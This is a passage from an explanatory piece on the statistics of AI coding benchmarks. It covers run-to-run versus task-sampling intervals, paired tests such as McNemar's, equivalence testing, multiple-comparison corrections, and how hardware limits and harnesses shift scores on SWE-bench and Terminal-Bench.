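*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of noise on the same runs. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. For each task, an engineer who knows the project wrote a change request and a reference solution. The median reference solution changes 471 lines. A grader awards partial credit for each requirement the agent's code meets. Seven models attempted every task five times in the same harness. One model had no valid run on one task, which left 3,495 scored runs.

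The researchers calculated the interval over tasks by averaging each model's five runs on each task and finding the standard error from the spread of those 100 averages. They calculated the run-to-run interval by scoring the whole benchmark five times, once for each round of attempts, and using the spread of the five totals. Both are 95% intervals, and all values in the table are in points.

| Model | Score | Interval over tasks | Run-to-run interval |
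|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

For six of the seven models, the interval over tasks is two to four times as wide as the run-to-run interval. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is nine times as wide, but that model's run-to-run interval of ±0.4 is probably so narrow because its five totals happened to land close together. Its results on single tasks varied more between runs than any other model's. All the run-to-run intervals are also too narrow because the researchers multiplied the standard error by 1.96, when the correct factor for five totals is 2.78. With that factor, the intervals would range from ±0.6 to ±2.7, and each would still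 be narrower than the same model's interval over tasks.

Vrdoljak and colleagues advise against reading much into differences of less than about five points between models ranked next to each other. The top two models differ by 3.6 points, and a paired test also shows no significant difference between them.

The researchers work for Toptal ExpertCrowd, which supplies the experts who wrote the tasks and has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks distinguish between models better than other benchmarks do. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark's quality, but less so about the intervals, since wide intervals don't help the company make that case.

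Terminal-Bench scores depend even more on the choice of tasks. Astra's interval over tasks is ±5.5 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, while a standard error of 5.2 points on Terminal-Bench gives ±10.2. The ExpertCrowd-SWE interval is narrower because that benchmark has 50% more tasks and gives partial credit, which moves task scores away from 0 and 100% and makes them vary less.

### Which interval gets printed

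Most public leaderboards for long coding benchmarks show only run-to-run intervals, if they show any. Snorkel AI does this for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Vrdoljak and colleagues do the same so that their intervals are comparable with those of Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. The ExpertCrowd-SWE leaderboard, however, shows intervals over tasks.

A score is a much less precise estimate of how a model would do on similar tasks than of how it does on the tasks in the test. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% ± 2.2, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If ±2.2 is a 95% run-to-run interval, the variance formula gives about ±6.4 for performance on other tasks of the same kind.

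Epoch AI plots error bars of one standard error on either side of the score for benchmarks it runs itself. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader has to roughly double its length to compare it with a 95% interval.

Other scores, like those in OpenAI's launch table, come with no interval. The summary line on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page also gave none in late November 2026, when it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. Under the assumptions above, a two-point lead with three attempts per task is 0.7 standard errors, even when both models are tested on the same 66 tasks.

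### When the usual interval is wrong

Most of the intervals above are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends this method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the method fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include nearly every long coding benchmark.

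They simulated tests with known pass rates, drawing 100 rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generating 200 sets of results for each rate and test size. They then counted how often the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

The method goes wrong because it estimates the standard error from the same few results as the score. If a strong agent gets lucky and its score approaches 100%, $s(1-s)$ shrinks, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too high. An agent that solves 20 out of 20 tasks gets an interval of zero width, and one that solves 64 of 66 gets an interval from 92.8% to 101.1%, which extends above the maximum possible score.

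Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. For a pass rate $\hat{p}$ on $N$ tasks with one attempt each, and with $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval is centred closer to 50% than the observed score is, and it never extends below 0% or above 100%. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 64 out of 66, it runs from 89.6% to 99.2%.

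The correction hardly matters for scores near the middle of the scale. For 38 passes on 66 tasks, or 57.6%, the normal method gives 45.7% to 69.5% and Wilson's gives 45.6% to 68.8%. Bowyer and colleagues call the normal method's loss of coverage "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a benchmark on which the best models score around 60%. Leaving out task-sampling noise causes a much larger error at that level. Their objection matters more when a benchmark nears saturation, or when a company reports separate scores for categories with ten tasks each.

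### Related tasks count for less

All the formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several bugs from one code repository, and an agent that knows the repository well may solve most of them. Miller applied clustered standard errors, a social science method that allows for correlation within each group, to language model tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

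The loss depends on the size of the groups and on how similar results are within them. If each group has $m$ tasks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same group, then $N$ tasks are worth

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0$ nothing is lost, and with $\rho = 1$ a whole group is worth a single task.

Scores can vary more when many tasks come from the same repository, even if results on those tasks are only weakly correlated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used the published results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Differences between repositories explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical agent's results. But when Qiu repeatedly drew 20 tasks from each of two repositories, scores varied 1.25 times as much as with 40 tasks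 drawn at random, making them about as precise as scores from 26 random tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories removed the extra variation.

Benchmark makers can therefore avoid much of the problem by drawing tasks from many repositories, as Datacurve did when it took DeepSWE's 113 tasks from 91 repositories. But tasks from different repositories can still be related. ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks come from 87 projects but only 17 engineers, an average of about six tasks per engineer, and one engineer's tasks may be similar in style and difficulty. If the correlation between tasks from the same engineer were 0.1, which is only a guess, the intervals over tasks would be about 22% wider, and Astra's would grow from ±5.5 to ±6.7 points.

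Clustered standard errors cannot fully correct for having very few groups in a test, because they estimate the differences between groups from those same few groups. Qiu found that an interval built by resampling whole repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one.

### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

A serious objection to the whole calculation is that nobody drew the Terminal-Bench tasks at random from a larger set. Contributors wrote them, reviewers selected them, and every model is now tested on the same 66. On this view, the benchmark is fixed, like a marathon course, and its scores don't need an error bar for other tasks that might have been chosen.

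A formula from survey statistics makes the objection exact. When a researcher samples $N$ items from a population of $M$, the variance from sampling is multiplied by $1 - N/M$. If the 66 tasks are the whole population, this factor is zero, and only run-to-run noise remains.

That is correct for a claim such as "Astra scored higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0". But few people need those 66 tasks solved, since the benchmark's makers already have a solution to each. OpenAI cited the score to support a claim about software engineering as a whole, where the population of tasks is far larger than 66.

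A benchmark's tasks can also change between versions. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team now calls Terminal-Bench a "continuous benchmark" and plans to keep adding and removing tasks. On version 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 34.1%. A month later, on version 4.0, Sol scored 37.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 44.5%, so Sol's lead of half a point became a 7.2-point lead for Claude Fable 5. Removing the tasks that models refused may have helped one model more than the other, but version 4.0 also changed time limits, computing resources and tests, which may have affected the gap too.

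The objection does expose a weakness in the standard error for other tasks, which covers only tasks that the same people might have written and selected in the same way. A company's own work may be very different. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tests this with tasks derived from recordings of people working in real terminals. Across the systems it covers, including eight leading models and six agents, it reports a correlation of only 0.20 between Terminal-Bench scores and scores on its own tasks. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from so few systems. With eight data points, the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8. Leading models also score close together, which lowers any correlation between two tests. The result is too weak to show that Terminal-Bench fails to predict performance on everyday terminal work, but it does not support assuming that a lead of a few points carries over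 to that work.

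## Comparing two models task by task

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 95% intervals over tasks overlap, running from 42.8% to 50.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 35.7% to 44.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the models task by task, and Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 6.5 points then had an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. That interval excludes zero, so the benchmark can distinguish the two models despite the overlap.

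### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Requiring two models' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of its score, so if the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only when the scores are more than 3.92 standard errors apart. But the difference between two independent scores has a standard error only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score, so a gap of about 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

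When both models attempt the same tasks, an even smaller gap can be enough, because difficulty that affects both scores cancels in the difference. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the individual tasks. If $r$ is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the difference is exactly as uncertain as a single score. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is then significant, half of what the overlap rule demands.

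Intervals that do not overlap can also mislead if they leave out task-sampling noise. The published run-to-run intervals on ExpertCrowd-SWE are 65.4% to 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.2% to 65.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These intervals do not overlap, but the difference between the models is not significant in the paired comparison over tasks.

### McNemar's test

The two leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the two agree.

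| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A passes | 378 | 18 |
| Agent A fails | 18 | 86 |

The 378 tasks that both agents pass add the same amount to both scores, and the 86 that both fail add nothing, so only the 36 discordant tasks can create a gap. If $b$ is the number of tasks that only agent A passes and $c$ the number that only agent B passes, the gap on $N$ tasks is $(b-c)/N$, which is zero here.

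Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. If the two agents are equally good, each discordant task is like a coin toss, equally likely to go to either agent. Each toss moves $b-c$ up or down by one, so after $b+c$ tosses its standard deviation is $\sqrt{b+c}$. The gap is significant at the 5% level when, approximately,

$$|b-c| \ge 1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

Suppose two agents disagree on 61 of 500 tasks. The square root of 61 is 7.8, and the gap must be about twice that, or just over 15 tasks (3.1 points). With 61 disagreements the gap is always an odd number, so a split of 38 to 23, a gap of 15, falls just short, and 39 to 22, a gap of 17, is enough. Treating the scores as independent would have required a gap of about 5.4 points at a pass rate of 75%.

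The size of a gap therefore does not by itself determine whether the gap is significant. The agents in each pair in the next table are ten tasks apart on a 500-task benchmark, so a leaderboard would show a two-point lead for all three pairs. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the agents were equally good.

| Discordant tasks | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|
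| 10 | 10 to 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 35 to 25 | 0.25 |

These p-values come from the exact version of the test, which adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using the square-root approximation. The two versions occasionally lead to different conclusions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two small open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, that score 0.46 points apart on a benchmark with 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. A lead that is significant in only one version of the test is weak evidence.

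Under the exact test, a gap of fewer than six tasks can't be significant, because five discordant tasks that all favour one model give p = 0.06, while six give p = 0.03. Six tasks is a large gap on a small benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, it is 9.1 points, so a two-point lead could not be significant if each model made a single attempt per task.

### What the SWE-bench results show

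Liu and colleagues used the pass-or-fail results that the SWE-bench maintainers publish for every task, and did not run any models themselves. The results cover 254 submissions to four versions of the benchmark, each a model in its developer's chosen harness. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so the audit includes none of the models in the GPT-6 Astra launch table.

Among the thirty highest-scoring submissions on SWE-bench Verified, none of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly. The median gap was one task, with 61 discordant tasks (those that only one of the two submissions solved), and the lowest p-value was 0.545. Entries up to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

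The same test found significant differences between 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks. The median gap was 42 tasks, or 1.8 points, so a benchmark of that size can confirm some differences of about two points. But its 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, and neighbours are much further apart than on Verified, so running the Verified leaders on all 2,294 tasks might not separate them.

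Liu and colleagues call a task informative for a group of agents if at least one of them solves it and at least one does not. The number of informative tasks falls quickly for groups nearer the top of the Verified leaderboard.

| Group | Solved by all | Solved by none | Informative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
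| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks are informative. The share is lower among the top ten partly because a smaller group is less likely to contain an agent that differs from the rest. Still, for someone choosing among those ten, two thirds of the tasks have no effect on the order.

Removing the uninformative tasks makes a leaderboard look more decisive without adding any information. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that are informative for the top twenty, the gap between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. There were still no significant differences between neighbours, because tasks that both models solved or both failed had already cancelled out in the paired test. A developer could widen a lead the same way by reporting scores on a "hard subset" of a benchmark.

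### Nested solutions and the price of more tasks

Two agents with similar scores could have different strengths, each solving many tasks that the other fails. On SWE-bench Verified they mostly do not. Liu and colleagues measured nesting, the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger agent also solves:

$$\text{nesting} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

A nesting value of 1 means that the stronger agent, $A$, solves every task the weaker agent, $B$, solves. Some overlap would occur by chance, since an agent that solves 77% of all tasks would solve about 77% of any random selection. Among the 16 agents that solve at least 370 tasks, the median nesting was 0.935, compared with the 0.774 expected from their scores alone. Choosing the better of the top two agents on every task would raise the total only from 396 to 414, and this is impossible in practice without knowing the answers.

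Adding more tasks of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to separate the leaders, because they would again all solve or all fail most of them. Suppose two agents disagree on 54 of 500 tasks, with one agent solving 28 of those and the other solving 26. If those proportions stayed the same, the benchmark would need to be 52 times larger, or about 26,000 tasks, before the gap became significant. If the agents disagreed just as often but 60% of the disagreements favoured one of them, about 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend judging new tasks by whether they produce disagreements that mostly favour one agent.

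The word "converged" in their title is stronger than the tests can support. Every submission is a single run, and two runs of the same agent also give different results on some tasks. On a 500-task benchmark, two runs of an agent whose score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points would differ on about 61 tasks, the same number as the median neighbouring pair. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points for the open models they tested. Much of the mismatch between neighbours could therefore be luck, which may hide small but real differences in ability.

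### When a task has more than two outcomes

McNemar's test needs one pass or fail per task. If each agent makes five attempts at each task, or the grader gives partial credit, the evaluator instead calculates the difference between the agents' average scores on each task and averages those differences.

Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for ExpertCrowd-SWE. They randomly resampled the 100 tasks 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference each time to get a 95% interval. For the p-values, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the task differences at random and checked how often the average was as large as the real one. This works because, if the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one model as the other.

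| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Tasks won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | +3.6 | −1.4 to +9.7 | 53 / 6 / 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | +17.2 | +11.8 to +22.1 | 70 / 2 / 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | +6.5 | +1.6 to +10.5 | 63 / 3 / 33 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +1.0 | −2.2 to +3.5 | 64 / 4 / 32 |

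The p-value for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is 0.20, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 3.6-point lead is not statistically significant, even though it is nearly twice Astra's launch lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and comes from a benchmark with 50% more tasks.

Counting wins can give a different answer from averaging scores. Qwen 3.8 Max beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and loses on 32, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 in a coin-toss test. Yet their average scores are one point apart, because Qwen's wins are smaller on average than its losses. Whether Qwen is better depends on whether a user cares more about how often it scores higher or how much of the work it completes.

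The top two models' scores on the 100 tasks have a correlation of 0.42. If pairs of models were equally correlated on Terminal-Bench 4.0, comparing them task by task would narrow the intervals for other tasks of the same kind by about a quarter. The interval for Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 would run from about −9 to 13 points, instead of −12.4 to 16.6. The interval for its 20.6-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol would run from about 10 to 31 points. The correlation may be different on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but even a much higher one would not make the 2.1-point lead significant.

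### Whether runs or tasks cause more of the noise

For single scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE, task-sampling noise was larger than run-to-run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of results on individual questions and reports that run-to-run noise is typically larger than task-sampling noise when two models are paired.

The findings are compatible because pairing affects the two kinds of noise differently. Shared task difficulty cancels in the difference between two models. Run-to-run luck does not, because each model has its own, and the two variances add up. With $K$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks, the variance of the difference is

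$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p_A - p_B) + \frac{\overline{p_A(1-p_A)} + \overline{p_B(1-p_B)}}{K}\right].$$

The next table uses the values assumed earlier for Terminal-Bench, where $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.164 and the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.08 for each model. Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' chances of passing each task. The last two columns give the two terms in the brackets.

| What the evaluator measures | Attempts per task | From tasks | From runs |
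|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 1 | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| Difference, $r = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Difference, $r = 0.9$ | 5 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Difference, $r = 0.4$ | 5 | 0.197 | 0.032 |

When two models are very similar and each attempts every task once, variation between runs causes most of the noise. With five attempts per task, variation between runs and the choice of tasks contribute about equally. When the models find different tasks hard, the choice of tasks causes most of the noise, even in a paired comparison.

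One of Wang's coding examples compares two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state during training) and were then trained differently. On SWE-bench Verified, the task-sampling part of the standard error of their difference was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. With one attempt per task, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints, with no new tasks, raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

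Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra come from different companies and are much less alike. The standard error of their difference on ExpertCrowd-SWE is about 2.8 points. Taken at face value, the published run-to-run intervals imply that runs contribute about 1.2 points and tasks about 2.5 (the total is the square root of the sum of their squares). With one attempt per task instead of five, the run-to-run part would also be about 2.8 points, roughly as large as the task part. This split is rough because five benchmark totals are too few to estimate run-to-run noise well.

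More attempts at each task are therefore most useful to a developer comparing two versions of one model. Someone comparing models from different companies will usually learn more from new tasks once each model has attempted the existing ones several times.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have access to individual results. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one score. At Astra's launch score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, that is 6.1 points, so a lead must reach about 12 points to be significant after a single run. On SWE-bench Verified, at a pass rate of 75%, the rule gives a standard error of 1.9 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 implied by 61 discordant tasks. Wang's derivation assumes that both agents have the same chance of passing any given task, so their results differ only by luck, and that most tasks are either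 very easy or very hard. The rule works less well for unusual pairs of agents, and Wang did not account for groups of related tasks.

Kotawala shows how much such groups can matter in a paired comparison. Two models were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, about 430 would have been enough to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. But the advantage was concentrated in certain subjects, and correcting for this raised the required number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

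### A non-significant gap does not prove equality

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Astra includes both zero and nine points, so the benchmark is too small to rule out either a tie or a substantial lead. Vrdoljak and colleagues call the models "statistically tied", a term that would apply to any two models on a benchmark with few enough tasks. The term is misleading if readers take it to mean that the models are equally good.

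Showing that two models are practically equal requires a different test. The evaluator first declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that model A is worse than model B by more than the margin and another to reject that it is better by more than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

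The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified would just pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points, since their gap is zero and, with 36 discordant tasks, the 90% interval is ±1.97 points. But Liu and colleagues did not set a margin, and choosing one after seeing the results defeats its purpose. A pair with a one-task gap and the median 61 discordant tasks would fail at two points but pass at three. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra would fail even at five points, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −1 to 8 points.

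If the true difference is zero and the models disagree on a share $d$ of the tasks, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of $m$ requires

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.28)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

tasks. For models that disagree as often as SWE-bench neighbours, a two-point margin takes about 2,600 tasks and a one-point margin about 10,400. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. That gives only a 60% chance of passing, because the observed difference has to stay within the margin on both sides, so Singh's published requirements are more than a quarter too low.

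Claims of equality rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. A compressed model stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. None of the claims stated a numerical margin in advance. In a collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models scored exactly the same as their originals, but 128 of these got a different set of questions right.

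A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence test to check whether the gap between a model's scores in the two languages is smaller than ten points. McNemar's test found a significant gap for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so all four also passed the equivalence test. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for comparing leading coding agents. For a company choosing between two agents, the right margin depends on how much one more solved task in a hundred is worth compared with any difference in price.

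### Many comparisons at once

A 5% significance level limits the risk of a false positive in a single comparison. The top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified form 435 pairs, so even if all the entries were equally good, about 22 pairs would appear significantly different on average. A launch table has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company tests a new model and an equally good rival on six independent benchmarks, the new model has a 14% chance of at least one "significant" win, and the company can list that benchmark first.

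The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false positive. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, a slightly weaker one to the next smallest, and so on until a comparison misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the differences the analyst reports as significant.

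Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In Kotawala's analysis of 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions needed. In the SWE-bench audit, 194 of the 435 pairs differed significantly without correction, but only 41 did with Holm's method. A single comparison chosen in advance, such as whether Astra is better than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, needs no correction.

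Liu and colleagues suggest replacing strict ranks with tiers. They move down the list from the top entry, adding each agent to the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader. An agent that is significantly worse starts a new tier. This divides the top thirty into tiers of 8, 12 and 10 agents, or into two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction. The boundaries are partly arbitrary. Without the correction, the last agent in the top tier solves 382 tasks and the first in the next tier solves 378, a difference that is not significant. Agents in the same tier are also not necessarily equal.

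Rank intervals avoid fixed boundaries. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares each model with every other, applies Holm's correction, and counts how many are significantly better and how many significantly worse. In a list of thirty, a model with two significantly better rivals and ten significantly worse ones would rank between 3rd and 20th. A common alternative is to resample the test questions repeatedly and record how each model's rank changes. In simulations with tied models, resampling captured the full range of true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's method.

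## How hardware, agent software and refusals change a score

A paired comparison assumes that both agents worked under the same conditions. If one of them had more memory or a better harness, the comparison can show a clear difference that the models did not cause. Repeating the runs does not fix this, because a machine that is too small for a task affects every run.

### Memory limits and false failures

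When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to do the tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) attributes the mismatch to how the servers enforced resource limits.

Container software has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the server reserves for a container in advance. The kill limit is the amount at which the server shuts the container down, which ends the attempt. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends a single amount for each task, and Anthropic's servers used that amount for both settings.

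Suppose a container is allocated 4 gigabytes of memory, and the agent compiles a program that needs 3 gigabytes most of the time but 4.2 for one second. The server kills the container and the agent fails the task. The official leaderboard runs used a hosting company that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation, so the same attempt could have passed there.

Anthropic then tested one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives error rates.

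| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra memory, up to three times the specification, mostly stopped the servers from killing containers during short spikes in memory use. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the score was within noise (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway.

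Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, those attempts would explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. The other two points or so must come from tasks that the agent had previously failed without crashing. The extra memory made the benchmark easier because the agent could install large libraries and run memory-intensive processes and test suites.

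The memory limit can affect how models compare on one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on each other). Some models start by installing the standard Python libraries for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models code the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Models that happen to use little memory therefore have an advantage under a tight limit that disappears under a generous one.

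Anthropic repeated the test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score again rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points at five times the original amount. SWE-bench tasks use less memory, so a smaller effect makes sense.

### How much of a gap hardware can explain

If two models run on identical machines, much of the hardware effect cancels out, but some could remain because the size of the effect varied among the Anthropic models tested. Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. Hardware would add the full six points to a gap only if one model ran under the strictest setting and the other with no cap.

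Time limits and slow connections can also affect a score. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they did not measure this effect.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings. It chose this threshold because moderate changes in resources moved the score by just under 2 points, and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2.

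That allowance for sampling error is too low for a typical leaderboard entry. With five attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, a score near 60% has a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points, even if all attempts are independent. The hardware part of the rule also comes from one benchmark, and SWE-bench was less sensitive to hardware. The rule justifies dismissing a two-point lead between undocumented setups, but not trusting a four-point lead.

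The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, and the team then chose a reasonable level that did not affect the results. Leading models rarely or never reach the new eight-hour limit. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The team assigns a new major version number when it changes an agent's resources, so evaluators must rerun the models instead of carrying over old scores.

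Time and response-length limits that suit most models can still lower another model's score. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, or about 65 million per attempt, compared with 6.5 billion in total for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum length of a single response. The Terminal-Bench team had not switched on a setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens, and says that doing so might have helped.

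### One model in many harnesses

The harness can change a score more than the hardware does, at least on public leaderboards. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between neighbouring leaders on SWE-bench Verified, and they also compared submissions that used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 across eight harnesses and 15.6 points for GPT-4o across six. By comparison, the thirty highest-scoring submissions span 8.8 points.

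Luck cannot explain a range that wide. If nine equally good agents each completed one run, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst scores would be about 4.5 points apart on average.

The harness may not be the whole explanation either, because each team chose its own model rather than being assigned one at random. Teams also wrote their own software and decided how much work to put into tuning it to the model, and some may have had better access to a model than others. Only 61 of the 134 submissions name a single identifiable model, so the comparison leaves out more than half of the leaderboard.

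A harness can also change while keeping its name. The consulting company EPAM submitted its harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Across the five model-harness combinations that appear more than once, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 5.4 points.

An analyst cannot subtract a fixed "harness bonus" from each score, because how much one harness outscores another depends on the model. Liu and colleagues examined nine leads of one harness over another, each with two different models. Six of the leads changed significantly when the model changed, after correction for multiple comparisons. EPAM's harness beat another, SWE-agent, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The order of EPAM's harness and a third one, Agentless, reversed when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a swing of 15.1 points.

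Terminal-Bench scores show a similar spread. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The highest, in a harness called ForgeCode, scored 79.8%. The benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, scored 62.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Code came last with 58.0%. The 21.8-point range is slightly larger than GPT-6 Astra's gain over its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

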